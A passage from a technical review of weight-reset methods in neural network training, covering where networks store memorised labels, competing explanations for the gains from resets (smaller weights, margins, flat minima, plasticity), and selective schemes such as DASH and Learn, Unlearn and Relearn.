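Accuracy fell more on the hard images in every row, but only the mildest disturbances left accuracy on the easy ones intact. Giving a fifth of the weights new random values more than halved the network's accuracy on easy images. Resets therefore damage general knowledge too, and rely on further training to restore it.

Part of the difference follows from how the test defines difficulty. A small margin means the network scores the right class only slightly above the next one, so a small disturbance can flip the answer. Suppose a reset shifts every margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. An example with a margin of 2 then flips about 2% of the time, and one with a margin of 0.2 about 42% of the time, whatever the network used to classify them. The test with random labels avoids this circularity because its groups don't depend on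 margins. But a network can fit mislabelled images perfectly and still have smaller margins on them, so the test can't show whether a difference between the groups comes from separate storage or just from smaller margins.

Selective forgetting also does not guarantee a useful reset. Zeroing the smallest weights was the most selective disturbance on ImageNet, yet resetting the smallest weights barely helped in Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' toy task. Disturbing random subsets of weights also caused selective forgetting, but knowledge evolution did worse than equally long plain training. The hypothesis can explain both failures, because these resets may leave the network too little to relearn. If so, a useful reset needs the right amount of forgetting as well as the right kind, and Zhou and colleagues do not say how to find that amount in advance.

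### What improves during relearning

Zhou and colleagues considered two reasons why later-layer forgetting might help. The upper layers might improve because they learn on top of trained lower layers instead of partly trained ones, or the lower layers might improve because they keep training while the layers above them change. To distinguish between these explanations, they trained a ResNet-18 on Flower-102 and froze parts of it in every training stage after the first.

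| Lower layers | Upper layers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep training | New random values, then train | Clear gain |
| Frozen | New random values, then train | No significant gain |
| Keep training | New random values, then frozen | Significant gain |
| Keep training | The same random values every time, frozen | Much smaller gain |
| New random values, then train | Keep their values and train | Worse than plain training |

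When the upper layers were frozen, the output layer still trained.

The second and third rows both count against the idea that a reset works by clearing memorised details out of the upper layers. In the second, those layers started afresh at every stage, above lower layers that had finished training, but the network did not improve. In the third, the upper layers were frozen and held nothing learned in training, so the network had to fit its examples using the lower layers and the output layer. Accuracy on new images still rose from stage to stage.

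Zhou and colleagues conclude from the fourth row that the lower layers need varied conditions, because features that work under many different upper layers are more likely to be general. But that control also greatly reduces forgetting. Resetting frozen layers to the values they already have changes nothing, so the stages amount to nearly one long run. The smaller gain could therefore come from the lack of variety or from the reduced forgetting. It would also fit RIFLE's explanation, that resetting the top restores the gradient to the lower layers.

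Resetting the lowest layers does harm, as the last row shows, but this does not necessarily mean that the upper layers memorise more. Every upper layer depends on the features below it, so resetting the lower layers makes the upper ones useless until they adapt. That alone is a good reason to spare the lower layers.

These experiments all used one network and one data set, with ten training images per class and three runs of each version. Nobody has shown that the lower layers improve in the same way on larger data sets, where later-layer forgetting gave smaller gains or none.

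Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect in artificial languages. They trained a network to name 32 coloured shapes with two-symbol messages. For half of the objects, one symbol always stood for the shape and the other for the colour. For the rest, the messages followed no pattern, so the network had to memorise them. Every disturbance they tried damaged the memorised messages more than the regular ones. In a game where a speaker network describes an object and a listener network has to identify it, partly resetting both produced more regular languages than resetting only the listener.

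### Prediction depth

Zhou and colleagues chose to reset the upper layers because of prediction depth, a measure from Baldock and colleagues that estimates the layer at which a network reaches its final prediction for an image. After each layer, the method finds the 30 training images whose representations are closest to that of the image and takes a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every vote matches the network's final prediction.

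Suppose a network is trained on two photographs of cats, one of them wrongly labelled "truck", and the votes go as follows.

| Vote taken after | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Output | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled cat | dog | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | 1 |
| Cat labelled "truck" | dog | cat | cat | cat | truck | truck | 4 |

Baldock and colleagues found that mislabelled and visually confusing images had greater prediction depths than clear ones. Average depth also rose with the difficulty of the data set, from Fashion-MNIST through SVHN and CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. Networks trained from different random starts gave closely matching depths for the same image, so depth depends mostly on the image and the task.

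An image's depth can depend on whether it was in the training set. A mislabelled image usually has a small depth if it was left out of training, because the network quickly and confidently assigns it to the class it looks like. If it was in the training set, its depth is large, because the network has to override that early prediction to produce the given label.

In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised, the earlier layers placed mislabelled images among images of their true class, while the last layers placed them among images of the class they were wrongly assigned. Similarly, during training, a network at first predicts the true class of a mislabelled image and later memorises the wrong one.

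Upper layers can also turn correct predictions on new images into wrong ones. Baldock and colleagues picked the 100 held-out CIFAR-10 images that best fitted the description "ambiguous unless the label is given". The full network classified 25% of them correctly, while a vote after the fourth layer was correct on 98%. These are extreme cases, and the full network is far more accurate overall than an early vote.

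Zhou and colleagues classified images by a vote among the three nearest neighbours after each block of a ResNet-18 trained on Flower-102. Longer training made the votes accurate at earlier layers in every method, but later-layer forgetting had the largest effect, with nearly perfect votes on the training images by the sixth layer. They interpret this as difficult examples being relearned through simpler features.

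The shift alone can't confirm that interpretation, because the votes were on training images, and lower layers that had memorised the flowers would also group them correctly. The higher test accuracy suggests that the features became more general, but votes on unseen images would test this more directly. Baldock and colleagues also explicitly do not claim that reducing prediction depth is enough for good accuracy.

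### Do the upper layers hold the memorised examples?

Prediction depth shows where the network's answer changes, but the information behind the change could come from an earlier layer that recorded some peculiarity of the image, with the upper layers only acting on it. To find where memorised content is stored, researchers have to change the layers and measure what the network loses.

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) found evidence in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* that memorisation occurs in the upper layers. They trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with half the labels randomised and no regularisation, until it fitted all the training data. At each layer, they measured how easily flat boundaries could separate the classes. The early layers still grouped mislabelled images by their true class, and grouping by the random labels appeared abruptly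 in the last few layers.

They then restored one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier epoch, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Restoring the last convolutional layer gave more than 90% of the best early-stopped network's accuracy on test images. Restoring the early layers did not undo the memorisation in this way.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, ran similar interventions and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained two ResNets and a small vision transformer on image sets with 10% wrong labels, and tracked accuracy on the mislabelled training images. Until epoch 30, the network fitted fewer than 20% of the wrong labels. Yet resetting one of the finished network's last layers to its weights from before epoch 30 barely lowered accuracy on the mislabelled images. The layers that mattered for these images differed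 between architectures, and were mostly the same ones that mattered for correctly labelled images.

Their retraining experiment is closer to a reset. They returned one layer of a ResNet-9 to its starting values, froze the rest of the network, and trained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have kept enough information to bring the errors back. If the wrong labels do not return, the result is inconclusive, because the layer may have stored them or may have found a different way to fit the correct images.

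Maini and colleagues also switched off individual channels (the separate outputs of a convolutional layer) until the network changed its answer for an image. This took about 5 channels for a mislabelled image and 16 for a correctly labelled one. The most important channels were spread across several layers, in a similar way for both kinds of image. A network can therefore memorise an example with few units, but those units need not be near the output.

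They found that while the network was memorising, the average gradients from correctly and wrongly labelled images pointed in nearly opposite directions in each layer, whereas Bae and colleagues had found them almost at right angles. Stephenson and colleagues and Maini and colleagues agree that late in training the wrong labels contribute about as much to the gradient as the correct ones, including in the early layers. Training therefore pushes every layer to fit the wrong labels, even if some layers change more than others.

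Different measurements may explain part of the disagreement about where networks store memorised examples. Stephenson and colleagues randomised half of the labels and judged success mainly by test accuracy, while Maini and colleagues changed a tenth of the labels and counted the wrong ones that were memorised. A network can regain test accuracy without forgetting all the wrong labels. Architecture is a less likely explanation, since Stephenson and colleagues report similar results for a ResNet-18.

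### Evidence from text and from 2026

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested whether the answer depends on the task. They fine-tuned four small 12-layer language models on 12 text-classification tasks with 15% of the labels changed. They replaced some layers with those of a copy trained on the correct labels, and counted how many wrong labels the network no longer predicted. In a control experiment where only two known layers could adapt to the noisy task, this method almost always identified those layers.

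Replacing a single layer usually removed less than 15% of the memorised errors. In the two tasks examined most closely, removing all of them required replacing seven to ten of the 12 layers. In every task, replacing the bottom six layers stopped the network from moving mislabelled examples to their wrong class, while replacing the top six did so in only a few tasks. Each layer moved the examples a little, so replacing layers near the top came too late to reverse the move.

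The better a model generalised on a task, the more its later layers took part in memorising, with a rank correlation of about 0.75 between generalisation and one measure of depth. This gives some support to both sides. Networks that learn good general features, possibly including image classifiers trained on plenty of data, may well memorise exceptions in later layers. Poorly generalising networks, which have the most to gain from resets, would then memorise in earlier layers.

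Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied passages that Pythia language models could continue word for word. They calculated how much simulated training updates in each layer changed the loss on those passages. All parts of the model contributed, but the lowest layers contributed most, and later training also did the most there to overwrite repeated passages. Setting a tiny share of the internal weights to zero stopped the recall and left the loss on other text almost unchanged. Eichin and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for images or wrong labels.

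Studies of language models also give conflicting locations for memorisation. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes earlier work that traced recall to lower layers and other work that reduced it by switching off attention in the highest layers, and it attributes the conflict to different forms of memorisation. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) suggests that early layers set up the recall and late layers turn it into output. If so, an intervention in the top layers could suppress a memorised answer without removing the information from the network.

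In image classifiers, memorised and general content may also be separable in the lower layers. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, added 500 images of pure noise with random labels to CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-20 until it had fitted everything. For each layer, they ranked the directions in which the weights can change by how much a change affects the network's output, averaged over the training images. Directions that matter to many images therefore rank above those that matter to only one. They then kept only the highest-ranking part of one layer's weights.

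In the first layer, keeping about 45 directions preserved nearly all the accuracy on real photographs, but the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise images the labels it had been trained to give them. In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise images rose together as more directions were kept, so no removal there affected only the memorised images.

The results were less clear-cut with wrong labels than with noise images. The first layer only partly separated the two kinds of content. One of the last convolutional layers also separated them, but the separation was clear only when Bernstein and colleagues calculated the directions from correctly labelled images.

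### Consequences for resetting only the top

These results cast more doubt on the reasoning behind top-only resets than on the accuracy gains. In Zhou and colleagues' freezing experiments, the improvement came from the lower layers, which could happen wherever the network stores its memorised examples. Resetting the top layers changes the conditions under which the lower layers train, and that alone may explain the benefit.

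Maini and colleagues' results do make it unlikely that resetting only the later layers erases most of what a network has memorised. On Flower-102, later-layer forgetting resets weights in only the last five of the ResNet-18's 18 layers. If wrong labels return after a single layer is reset and retrained on clean data, they should return more easily in ordinary schemes, where the mislabelled examples are still in the training set. Maini and colleagues tested one layer at a time, though, and resetting five together removes more of the information that could restore the errors.

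The best boundary probably has to be found by trial, since the layers that matter depend on the network and the task. For example, when Bae and colleagues returned part of a network to a checkpoint, the best part to return differed between their two networks. Maini and colleagues warn that treating only a few layers may be sub-optimal. The results also weaken Zaidi and colleagues' explanation for why the layerwise scheme beat shrink and perturb on noisy labels, because resetting deep layers more often matters less if those layers don't hold most of the memorised labels.

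A direct test would apply later-layer forgetting to data with known wrong labels and count how many of those labels the network still fits after each reset and each relearning stage. Zhou and colleagues compared accuracy on standard data sets without added errors, and measured selective forgetting only for resets of random weight subsets and small weights, so their experiments don't show how much memorised content their own later-layer scheme removes.

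## What else could explain the gain?

Besides erasing what a network has memorised, a reset usually makes the weights smaller and returns the network to a phase of training with large errors and large updates. Either change could improve accuracy on new data even if the network later memorised the same examples again. Researchers have linked the gain to smaller weights, larger margins on the training examples, flatter minima of the loss, and restored plasticity (the ability to learn).

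### Smaller weights

Weights tend to grow during training unless something limits them. Zaidi and colleagues tracked the overall size of a ResNet-18's weights in five-stage runs. Without regularisation, the size rose steadily under ordinary training, while shrink and perturb cut it at every reset. The network with resets finished with weights about as small as those of a network trained without resets but with augmentation, a cosine schedule and weight decay. When all the methods used these three techniques, they finished with weights of similar size, and resets no longer improved accuracy.

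These curves suggest that shrink and perturb has some of the same effect as weight decay. The experiment by Das and colleagues also suggests this, since weakly regularised networks did far better with small starting weights than with large ones.

But weight size can't be the whole explanation. In the unregularised runs, layerwise reinitialisation finished with larger weights than shrink and perturb, yet gained 5.5 points on CIFAR-100. Resets also kept their advantage under the full recipe when some labels were wrong, and Zaidi and colleagues conclude from this that small weights do not fully explain why shrink and perturb works. This argument has a gap, because the weight-size curves come from runs with correct labels. Fitting wrong labels may make the weights larger, so their sizes could have differed in the noisy runs even with weight decay.

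In networks with batch normalisation, the scale of the weights in most layers does not affect the output, so shrinking them cannot improve generalisation directly. The smaller weights matter mainly because they affect what happens when training resumes.

### Rescaling without resetting

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues separated shrinking from resetting in an appendix, using the harder version of their toy task, where the three informative numbers are half as large as usual. They compared three ways of training a small network for the same number of epochs:

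- Ordinary training, in one run.
- Rescaling, which splits training into five rounds and returns each layer's weights to their starting size between rounds.
- Rescaling with resets, which also gives new random values to the layers above the first in two rounds, to those above the second in the next two, and to the top layer in the last.

The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over 100 runs, for different strengths of an L2 penalty on the weights. Guessing gives 12.5%.

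| L2 penalty | Ordinary training | Rescaling | Rescaling with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 21 | 25 |
| 0.005 | 51 | 67 | 82 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 89 | 85 |
| 0.02 | 58 | 87 | 86 |
| 0.05 | 77 | 78 | 79 |
| 0.1 | 59 | 63 | 64 |

With a penalty of 0.01, rescaling alone beat ordinary training by 35 points, and adding resets lowered accuracy by 4 points. Resets clearly helped only with the weaker penalty of 0.005, where they added 15 points to rescaling. With the best penalty for each method, rescaling reached 89% accuracy, rescaling with resets 86% and ordinary training 77%. On this task, a well-chosen penalty and occasional rescaling made the resets unnecessary.

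Alabdulmohsin and colleagues say that this does not generally hold for photographs. In their VGG-16, rescaling and normalisation without resets left accuracy unchanged, while adding resets raised it by 8 to 9 points. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because rescaling without a penalty gained only 2 points on the toy task, and Alabdulmohsin's team trained the VGG-16 with a weight decay of just 0.00001. A fairer test on photographs would combine rescaling with a tuned weight decay.

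### Larger margins

The margin of a training example is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Several theoretical upper bounds on the generalisation gap increase with a measure of the size of the weights divided by the margin, so larger margins should go with a smaller gap if the weights stay the same size. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that such bounds are often loose but have been useful for ranking networks.

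The condition on weight size matters because scaling up the weights can enlarge a margin. In the two-class example used earlier for shrink and perturb, logits of 1 and 0.25 give a margin of 0.36 between the class probabilities. Multiplying both logits by eight raises the margin to 0.995 without changing the predicted class.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore measured both margins and weight size. They plotted the 400 smallest margins among the training images, measured in class probabilities. On Oxford-IIIT, a dataset of photographs of cat and dog breeds, layerwise reinitialisation gave considerably larger margins than ordinary training or the other reset schemes. To measure weight size, they passed 256 training images through each network and multiplied the size of the signal entering the output layer by the size of that layer's weights. The ratio of this product to its value under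 ordinary training clustered around 1, so the margins had grown without larger weights.

They also suggest how this happens. The network fits the training images faster in each new round, so its upper layers reach a good fit after less training and their weights stay small. Once the network classifies every image correctly, further training mostly lowers the loss by widening the margins.

If that account is right, better lower layers let the network fit the training data faster, and faster fitting widens the margins. The better lower layers could then explain both the wider margins and the higher test accuracy. The study did not include a causal test, which would widen the margins without resets, for example by adding a term to the loss, and check whether accuracy rises by a similar amount.

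### Flatter minima

A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Flat minima might generalise better because the loss on new data has its minimum in a slightly different place from the training loss. Suppose the two minima are 0.1 apart along one weight. If the curvature is 1, the loss on new data at the training minimum is ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005 above its lowest value. If the curvature is 100, it is 0.5 above.

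Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured flatness by adding Gaussian noise of increasing strength to all the weights of a trained network and recording how much its performance on the training images worsened. At every noise level, performance worsened less for the network trained with layerwise reinitialisation than for the one trained without resets.

This test can mislead, because two networks that compute the same function can respond differently to the same noise. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by weights w₁ and then w₂. With w₁ = w₂ = 1, noise of 0.1 on w₂ changes the output by 10%. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, the network gives the same outputs, but the same noise on w₂ changes them by 100%. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) corrects for this with filter normalisation, which scales the noise on each filter or layer by the size of its weights.

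Alabdulmohsin and colleagues rely on the finding that weight size was about the same with and without resets. But they measured the product of weight sizes across the whole network, which is also the same for the two networks in the example above. The layerwise scheme rescales some layers and inserts normalisation steps between them, which can change how weight size is distributed across layers. Their comparison would be more convincing if they had scaled the noise to each layer.

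Flatness and accuracy also improve together in training without resets. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) added Gaussian noise to the weights during gradient descent. On SVHN, this gave flatter minima and better test accuracy than plain gradient descent in three kinds of network. This is closer to a causal test because the noise was part of the training method. But weight noise also makes training more stable, so the higher accuracy may not come from flatness. The result is also weak evidence about the noise in shrink and perturb, which is added once per reset instead of at every step.

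### Two ways to lose plasticity

Loss of plasticity can mean that a network can no longer fit new training data (loss of trainability), or that it still fits the new data but does worse on unseen examples than a network trained from scratch (loss of generalisability). The warm-start gap is a loss of generalisability, since the warm-started networks fitted their training images.

In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) tested trainability and generalisability separately. To test trainability, they repeatedly trained a network on the same images, with new random labels each time. Random labels follow no rule, so only training accuracy matters. On handwritten digits, the training accuracy of a fully connected network without regularisation fell from 100% to the level of guessing after 50 sets of labels. To test generalisability, they trained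 a small language model to decode a cipher whose key changed with each task. Its score on unseen text fell to 20% after 50 keys. On this task, shrink and perturb preserved generalisation, while an L2 penalty and resets of inactive units did not.

A remedy that speeds up training may do nothing for generalisation. In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, four warm-start remedies made training loss fall faster but left test accuracy unchanged.

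"Restored plasticity" also names an effect without giving its cause. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) lists common explanations for plasticity loss, including inactive units, growing weights and changes in the curvature of the loss function. It notes that none of them explains plasticity loss consistently, and that earlier work found counterexamples for every proposed sign of it. Because plasticity is therefore difficult to measure directly, the paper uses performance as a proxy.

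The plasticity explanation applies most naturally when the training data change. Most of the reset experiments on images train a network on one fixed data set, so there is no new task to learn. Plasticity can explain the gain there only if what the network learns early limits what it can later learn from the same examples.

### Resets in reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence for such an early handicap comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards by trial and error. Many agents store their experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let an agent collect 100 data points in a simulated running task and then trained it on them 100,000 times. The agent never recovered, even with almost a million new data points. In another test, an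 agent failed because it trained nine times per step. A new agent with random weights improved rapidly when given the failed agent's replay buffer, so the failure came from the old weights and not from poor data.

The remedy is to periodically reset the network's last layers, or all of a small network, while keeping the replay buffer. Across a suite of simulated control tasks, this raised the average score of Soft Actor-Critic, a common algorithm, from 501 to 656. The benefit grew with the replay ratio, the number of training updates per environment step, and at 32 updates per step resets more than doubled the score. Emptying the buffer as well seriously hurt performance, and L2 penalties and dropout did not remove the bias in the same way.

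Full resets make the agent perform badly until it has relearned the task. Maheshwari and colleagues avoid this by using two networks. One acts while the other trains on the shared buffer, and at each reset the trained network takes over and the one that was acting is reset. With one update per step, ordinary full resets beat Soft Actor-Critic without resets by 9%, averaged over training, and the paired networks beat it by 26%. With four updates per step, the gains were 38% and 51%.

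The size of these gains does not carry over to training on a fixed set of photographs. An agent gathers its own data, so a better network also collects better examples, which improve it further. The shared buffer comparison is more useful because the data stayed the same and only the weights differed.

### Raising the effective learning rate

A network may lose plasticity because its update steps have become too small relative to its weights. As weights grow, the effective learning rate falls even if the nominal rate stays constant. Shrink and perturb with λ = 0.4 raises the effective rate at each reset by a factor of about 6.25 (1/0.4²) with plain gradient descent and 2.5 (1/0.4) with Adam.

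Lyle and colleagues tested whether the effective learning rate or weight size matters more in a case of grokking, where accuracy on new examples jumps suddenly long after a network has fitted its training data. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 117, with 20% of all pairs as training data. The network usually fitted these pairs within about 1,000 steps, and they continued training for a million. They let the weights grow or shrink freely in some runs and periodically rescaled them to their original size in others.

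Networks rescaled to keep the size of their weights constant still learned to generalise quickly and consistently, which should not have happened if grokking required small weights. Unconstrained networks needed strong weight decay to generalise reliably, and their learning rate mattered more than their weight decay. Lyle and colleagues conclude that weight decay helps here because it raises the effective learning rate.

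They could also trigger the jump in accuracy on new pairs by raising the learning rate. After several hundred thousand steps at a rate too low for grokking, raising it to 0.01 worked, but raising it to 0.001 did not. Only the larger rate noticeably changed the network's internal features, as measured by which units were active for each input.

Generalisation requires features to change, but the network must also be able to reach a good solution, so a high effective learning rate was not always enough. When the transformer included layer normalisation, which rescales the signal within each example, networks with rescaled weights failed to generalise at all. The normalisation made the inputs to the attention layer too large, and training could not correct this while the size of the weights was fixed. Adding weight decay to the normalisation layers' scale parameters solved the problem.

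In Zaidi and colleagues' study, a control that restarted the learning rate at each stage gave none of the gain from resets. This rules out the cyclic schedule as the explanation, but not the effective learning rate, because when weights grow from stage to stage, restarting the nominal rate only partly restores the effective rate. In Lyle and colleagues' warm-start experiments, raising the rate without controlling the weights also left a gap.

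The VGG-16 ablation is harder to reconcile with the effective learning rate explanation. Returning the weights of trained layers to their starting size should raise their effective learning rate, but doing so had no effect without resets. The explanation could still hold if the nominal rate of 0.003 was too low even after rescaling, as 0.001 was for the transformer.

In reinforcement learning, Lyle and colleagues compared raising the learning rate with resets in agents playing Atari games. With one update for every four steps in the environment, agents recovered faster after the learning rate was raised than after a reset, and reached higher final scores in most games. But a single gradual decrease in the learning rate did about as well, so repeated increases added little in this setting. With more updates per step, repeated increases helped more but made training unstable in some games.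 Stopping them after ten cycles and then keeping the rate low gave large improvements.

### When the data change gradually

Most studies of plasticity switch from one task to the next in a single step. Liu and Mou asked whether this sudden switch causes the loss of plasticity. For the random-label tasks, they gradually moved each image's target from the old label to a uniform distribution over all the classes, and then to the new label. For example, if an image's label changes from 3 to 7 among ten digits, the target a quarter of the way through is 0.55 for 3 and 0.05 for every other digit. Halfway through, it is 0.1 for every digit, and three quarters of the way through, it is 0.55 for 7 and 0.05 for the others.

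They varied the size of the steps between tasks. A sudden switch caused a large drop in training accuracy after about 20 tasks. Splitting the change into two steps helped somewhat, and with 50 small steps training accuracy stayed close to perfect. In the cipher task, where they replaced old examples with new ones a few at a time, smaller steps also preserved more of the network's ability to generalise.

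Liu and Mou argue that a small change in the task moves the minimum of the loss only slightly, so the network can follow it. They prove this for an idealised case, in which each change slightly stretches or rotates the loss surface and the network begins close to a well-shaped minimum. After a sudden change, the old weights may lie near a poor minimum of the new surface.

This weakens plasticity as an explanation for gains on fixed data. If most of the loss of plasticity comes from abrupt changes in the task, a network that trains on the same photographs throughout should lose little. The warm-start experiments fall in between, because the amount of data jumps but the kind of data stays the same. Liu and Mou studied sequences of tasks, so their results do not show how much early learning limits a network on unchanging data.

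Shrink and perturb kept networks trainable in the language tasks, but its results on the image sets were volatile, especially on Tiny ImageNet.

### Choosing when to reset

If resets restore plasticity, they should help most when plasticity has declined, and a measurement might show when it has. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) tested two such measurements in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation …*. They trained a network on a sequence of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels in a new order. Between tasks, they decided whether to reset all the weights and the optimiser.

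One rule estimates how many independent quantities are needed to describe recent fluctuations in the network's weight size, and triggers a reset when the estimate passes a threshold. The other triggers a reset when too many units have outputs that are small compared with the rest of their layer. The table gives average accuracy on each batch of images, measured before the network trained on that batch.

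| Tasks | No resets | Weight-size rule | Inactive-unit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered pixels | 84.5 | 87.3 | 88.0 |
| Reordered pixels with noise | 77.6 | 83.4 | 84.3 |

Both rules beat never resetting, and counting inactive units worked slightly better than the more elaborate estimate. The comparison does not include a reset before every task, so it can't show whether the timing of the resets helped. The accuracy measure rises with both fast learning and good generalisation, so it can't separate these two kinds of plasticity.

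### Which explanations fit together?

Smaller weights, flatter minima and restored plasticity may all be parts of one process. Near a minimum with curvature h, a gradient step with learning rate α multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − αh. If αh is above 2, the distance grows and the network leaves that minimum. With a learning rate of 0.1, the network can settle only where the curvature is below 20, and with a rate of 0.4 only where it is below 5. Shrinking the weights raises the effective learning rate, which can push the network out of a sharp minimum and into a flatter one while it rebuilds its features. Selective forgetting could also be part of this process, since larger steps would first disturb the network's fit to the examples with the smallest margins.

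The explanations disagree about whether a reset needs new random values. If the effective learning rate explains the gain, shrinking the weights or raising the learning rate should be enough. If a network improves because it has to relearn under varied conditions, the new values matter. Zhou and colleagues found a much smaller gain when they gave frozen upper layers the same random values at every stage, but Nikishin and colleagues found that resets still helped their agents when the new weights came from the same random seed each time. The results are not directly comparable because the upper layers could train only in the second experiment.

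One experiment could separate most of these accounts. It would train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 under the full recipe with 40% random labels, because that is where resets still help and weight decay already controls the size of the weights. Each version would apply a different change between stages, with the same total number of steps:

| Change between stages | Weight size | Effective learning rate | Learned information |
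|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same | Same | Kept |
| Shrink all weights to 40% | Falls | Rises 6.25-fold | Mostly kept |
| Shrink all weights to 40% and divide the learning rate by 6.25 | Falls | Same | Mostly kept |
| Multiply the learning rate by 6.25 | Same | Rises 6.25-fold | Kept |
| New random upper layers, scaled to the old layers' size | Same | Same | Partly erased |

If the higher learning rate alone matched shrink and perturb, the gain would not require small weights or fresh random values. If only the version with new upper layers improved, the benefit would come from erasing and relearning. Counting the wrong labels each network fits would show whether higher accuracy goes with less memorisation. If margins and flatness (measured with noise scaled to each layer) improved even in versions that did not become more accurate, they would probably be by-products rather than causes of the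 gain.

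## Can a reset remove what was memorised and keep the rest?

Shrink and perturb multiplies every weight by the same factor, whether the weight helps to recognise thousands of images or only one. If the weights shrink too little, training returns to much the same solution, but if they shrink too much, the remaining training goes to relearning what was lost.

The best reset strength depends on what the network can relearn. Oh and colleagues tested the simplified form of shrink and perturb, in which λ sets how far each weight moves back toward its starting value, with λ from 0.2 to 0.8. They added data in ten portions for five pairings of network and data set. When the network kept training on all the earlier portions, λ = 0.8 worked best in four of the five pairings. When it could train only on the newest portion, the best λ was lower in every pairing, between 0.2 and 0.6.

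It does not seem necessary to preserve the old network's behaviour exactly, at least when a smaller language model provides the starting weights for a larger one. In that setting, *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* found that shrinking each old weight to 20–40% of its value worked well.

Four methods from 2023 to 2026 try to escape the compromise by changing some parts of the network more than others.

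| Method | What decides the change | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| DASH | How well a group of weights agrees with the direction that lowers the loss | Each group shrinks by its own factor |
| Learn, Unlearn and Relearn | How much each weight affects the loss | The least important weights get random values |
| FIRE | The weights alone | Each layer moves to a nearby set of weights with no dominant directions |
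| Soft weight rescaling | How much each layer has grown | Each layer shrinks slightly at every step |

### Shrinking noise more than features

DASH (direction-aware shrinking) comes from a theoretical model of the warm-start problem. In this model, every image contains features it shares with other images of its class, plus its own noise. The network learns a feature only if that feature appears in enough of the images it has not yet fitted. When no feature is common enough, the network fits the remaining images by memorising their noise. Once the network has fitted an image in either way, that image produces no gradient, so it no longer helps the network learn other features.

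Suppose a network learns a feature only if at least 50 images it has not yet fitted contain it, and the feature appears in 80 images, 40 in each half of the data. A network trained from scratch on all the data learns the feature. A network trained on the first half has only 40 of these images, so it memorises their noise instead. When the second half arrives, the first 40 images are already fitted and produce no gradient, which leaves only the 40 new ones. The network memorises those too and never learns the feature.

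A reset that erased the noise would let the network learn from the first 40 images again. If it also kept the features learned so far, the network could match training from scratch in less time. The model also fits Ash and Adams's finding that the warm-start gap is larger when the first portion is smaller. With 70% of the data in the first portion, 56 images would contain the feature, and the network would learn it straight away.

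Real networks do not come with labels for features and noise, so DASH needs a substitute. For the group of weights w that feeds one unit, it compares the direction of w with −∇L, the direction in which a gradient step would move those weights:

w ← max(λ, cos(w, −∇L)) · w

The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The floor λ stops a group from shrinking to nothing. The next table applies the rule with λ = 0.3 to two groups that have the same weights.

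| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights w | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Downhill direction −∇L | (4, 3) | (4, −3) |
| Cosine similarity | (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96 | (12 − 12)/(5 × 5) = 0 |
| Factor | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| New weights | (2.88, 3.84) | (0.9, 1.2) |

Shrink and perturb with a factor of 0.4 would turn both groups into (1.2, 1.6) before adding noise. DASH leaves the first group almost unchanged, because training on the data still moves it further in the direction it already points. This should happen if the group encodes something that many images share. If a group encodes the noise in a few old images, training on the other images should not move it further in its current direction.

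The rule can only shrink a group as a whole, so it can't remove the noise from a unit that responds to both noise and a useful feature. It also depends on the gradient, which is weak and possibly misleading for a feature the network has already learned well.

In its designers' image-classification tests, DASH improved test accuracy and training efficiency. The claim that memorised noise causes the warm-start gap rests mainly on the theoretical model, where the noise is specified in advance. Higher accuracy on photographs is consistent with that claim but does not show which information the network lost.

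Han and colleagues independently compared DASH with other methods in warm-start tests. DASH did best for ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-100, ahead of FIRE and shrink and perturb, and they suggest that using data to guide a reset may suit transformers. DASH did worse than FIRE on the two convolutional networks.

When data was added in ten steps, DASH lost accuracy sharply each time, as a full reset did. Of the reset methods measured, DASH moved the weights furthest from their old values, so it seems to erase much besides noise.

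### Choosing weights by their effect on the loss

The team that later designed FOMO chose weights one at a time. Ramkumar, Arani and Zonooz (2023), in *Learn, Unlearn and Relearn*, train a network on one portion of the data, redraw its least important weights, and continue with the next portion. To score the weights, they imagine a switch m on each one, so that the network uses m × w instead of w. The slope of the loss with respect to the switch, measured at m = 1, is

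w × ∂L/∂w

The score is the absolute value of this product, divided by the sum over all weights. A weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.001 gets 0.002 before the division, and a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.05 gets 0.005. The smaller weight therefore ranks higher, although dense-sparse-dense training would remove it first. The method calculates the scores on 20% of the current portion, keeps a fixed share of the weights (80% in one analysis), and gives the rest new random values.

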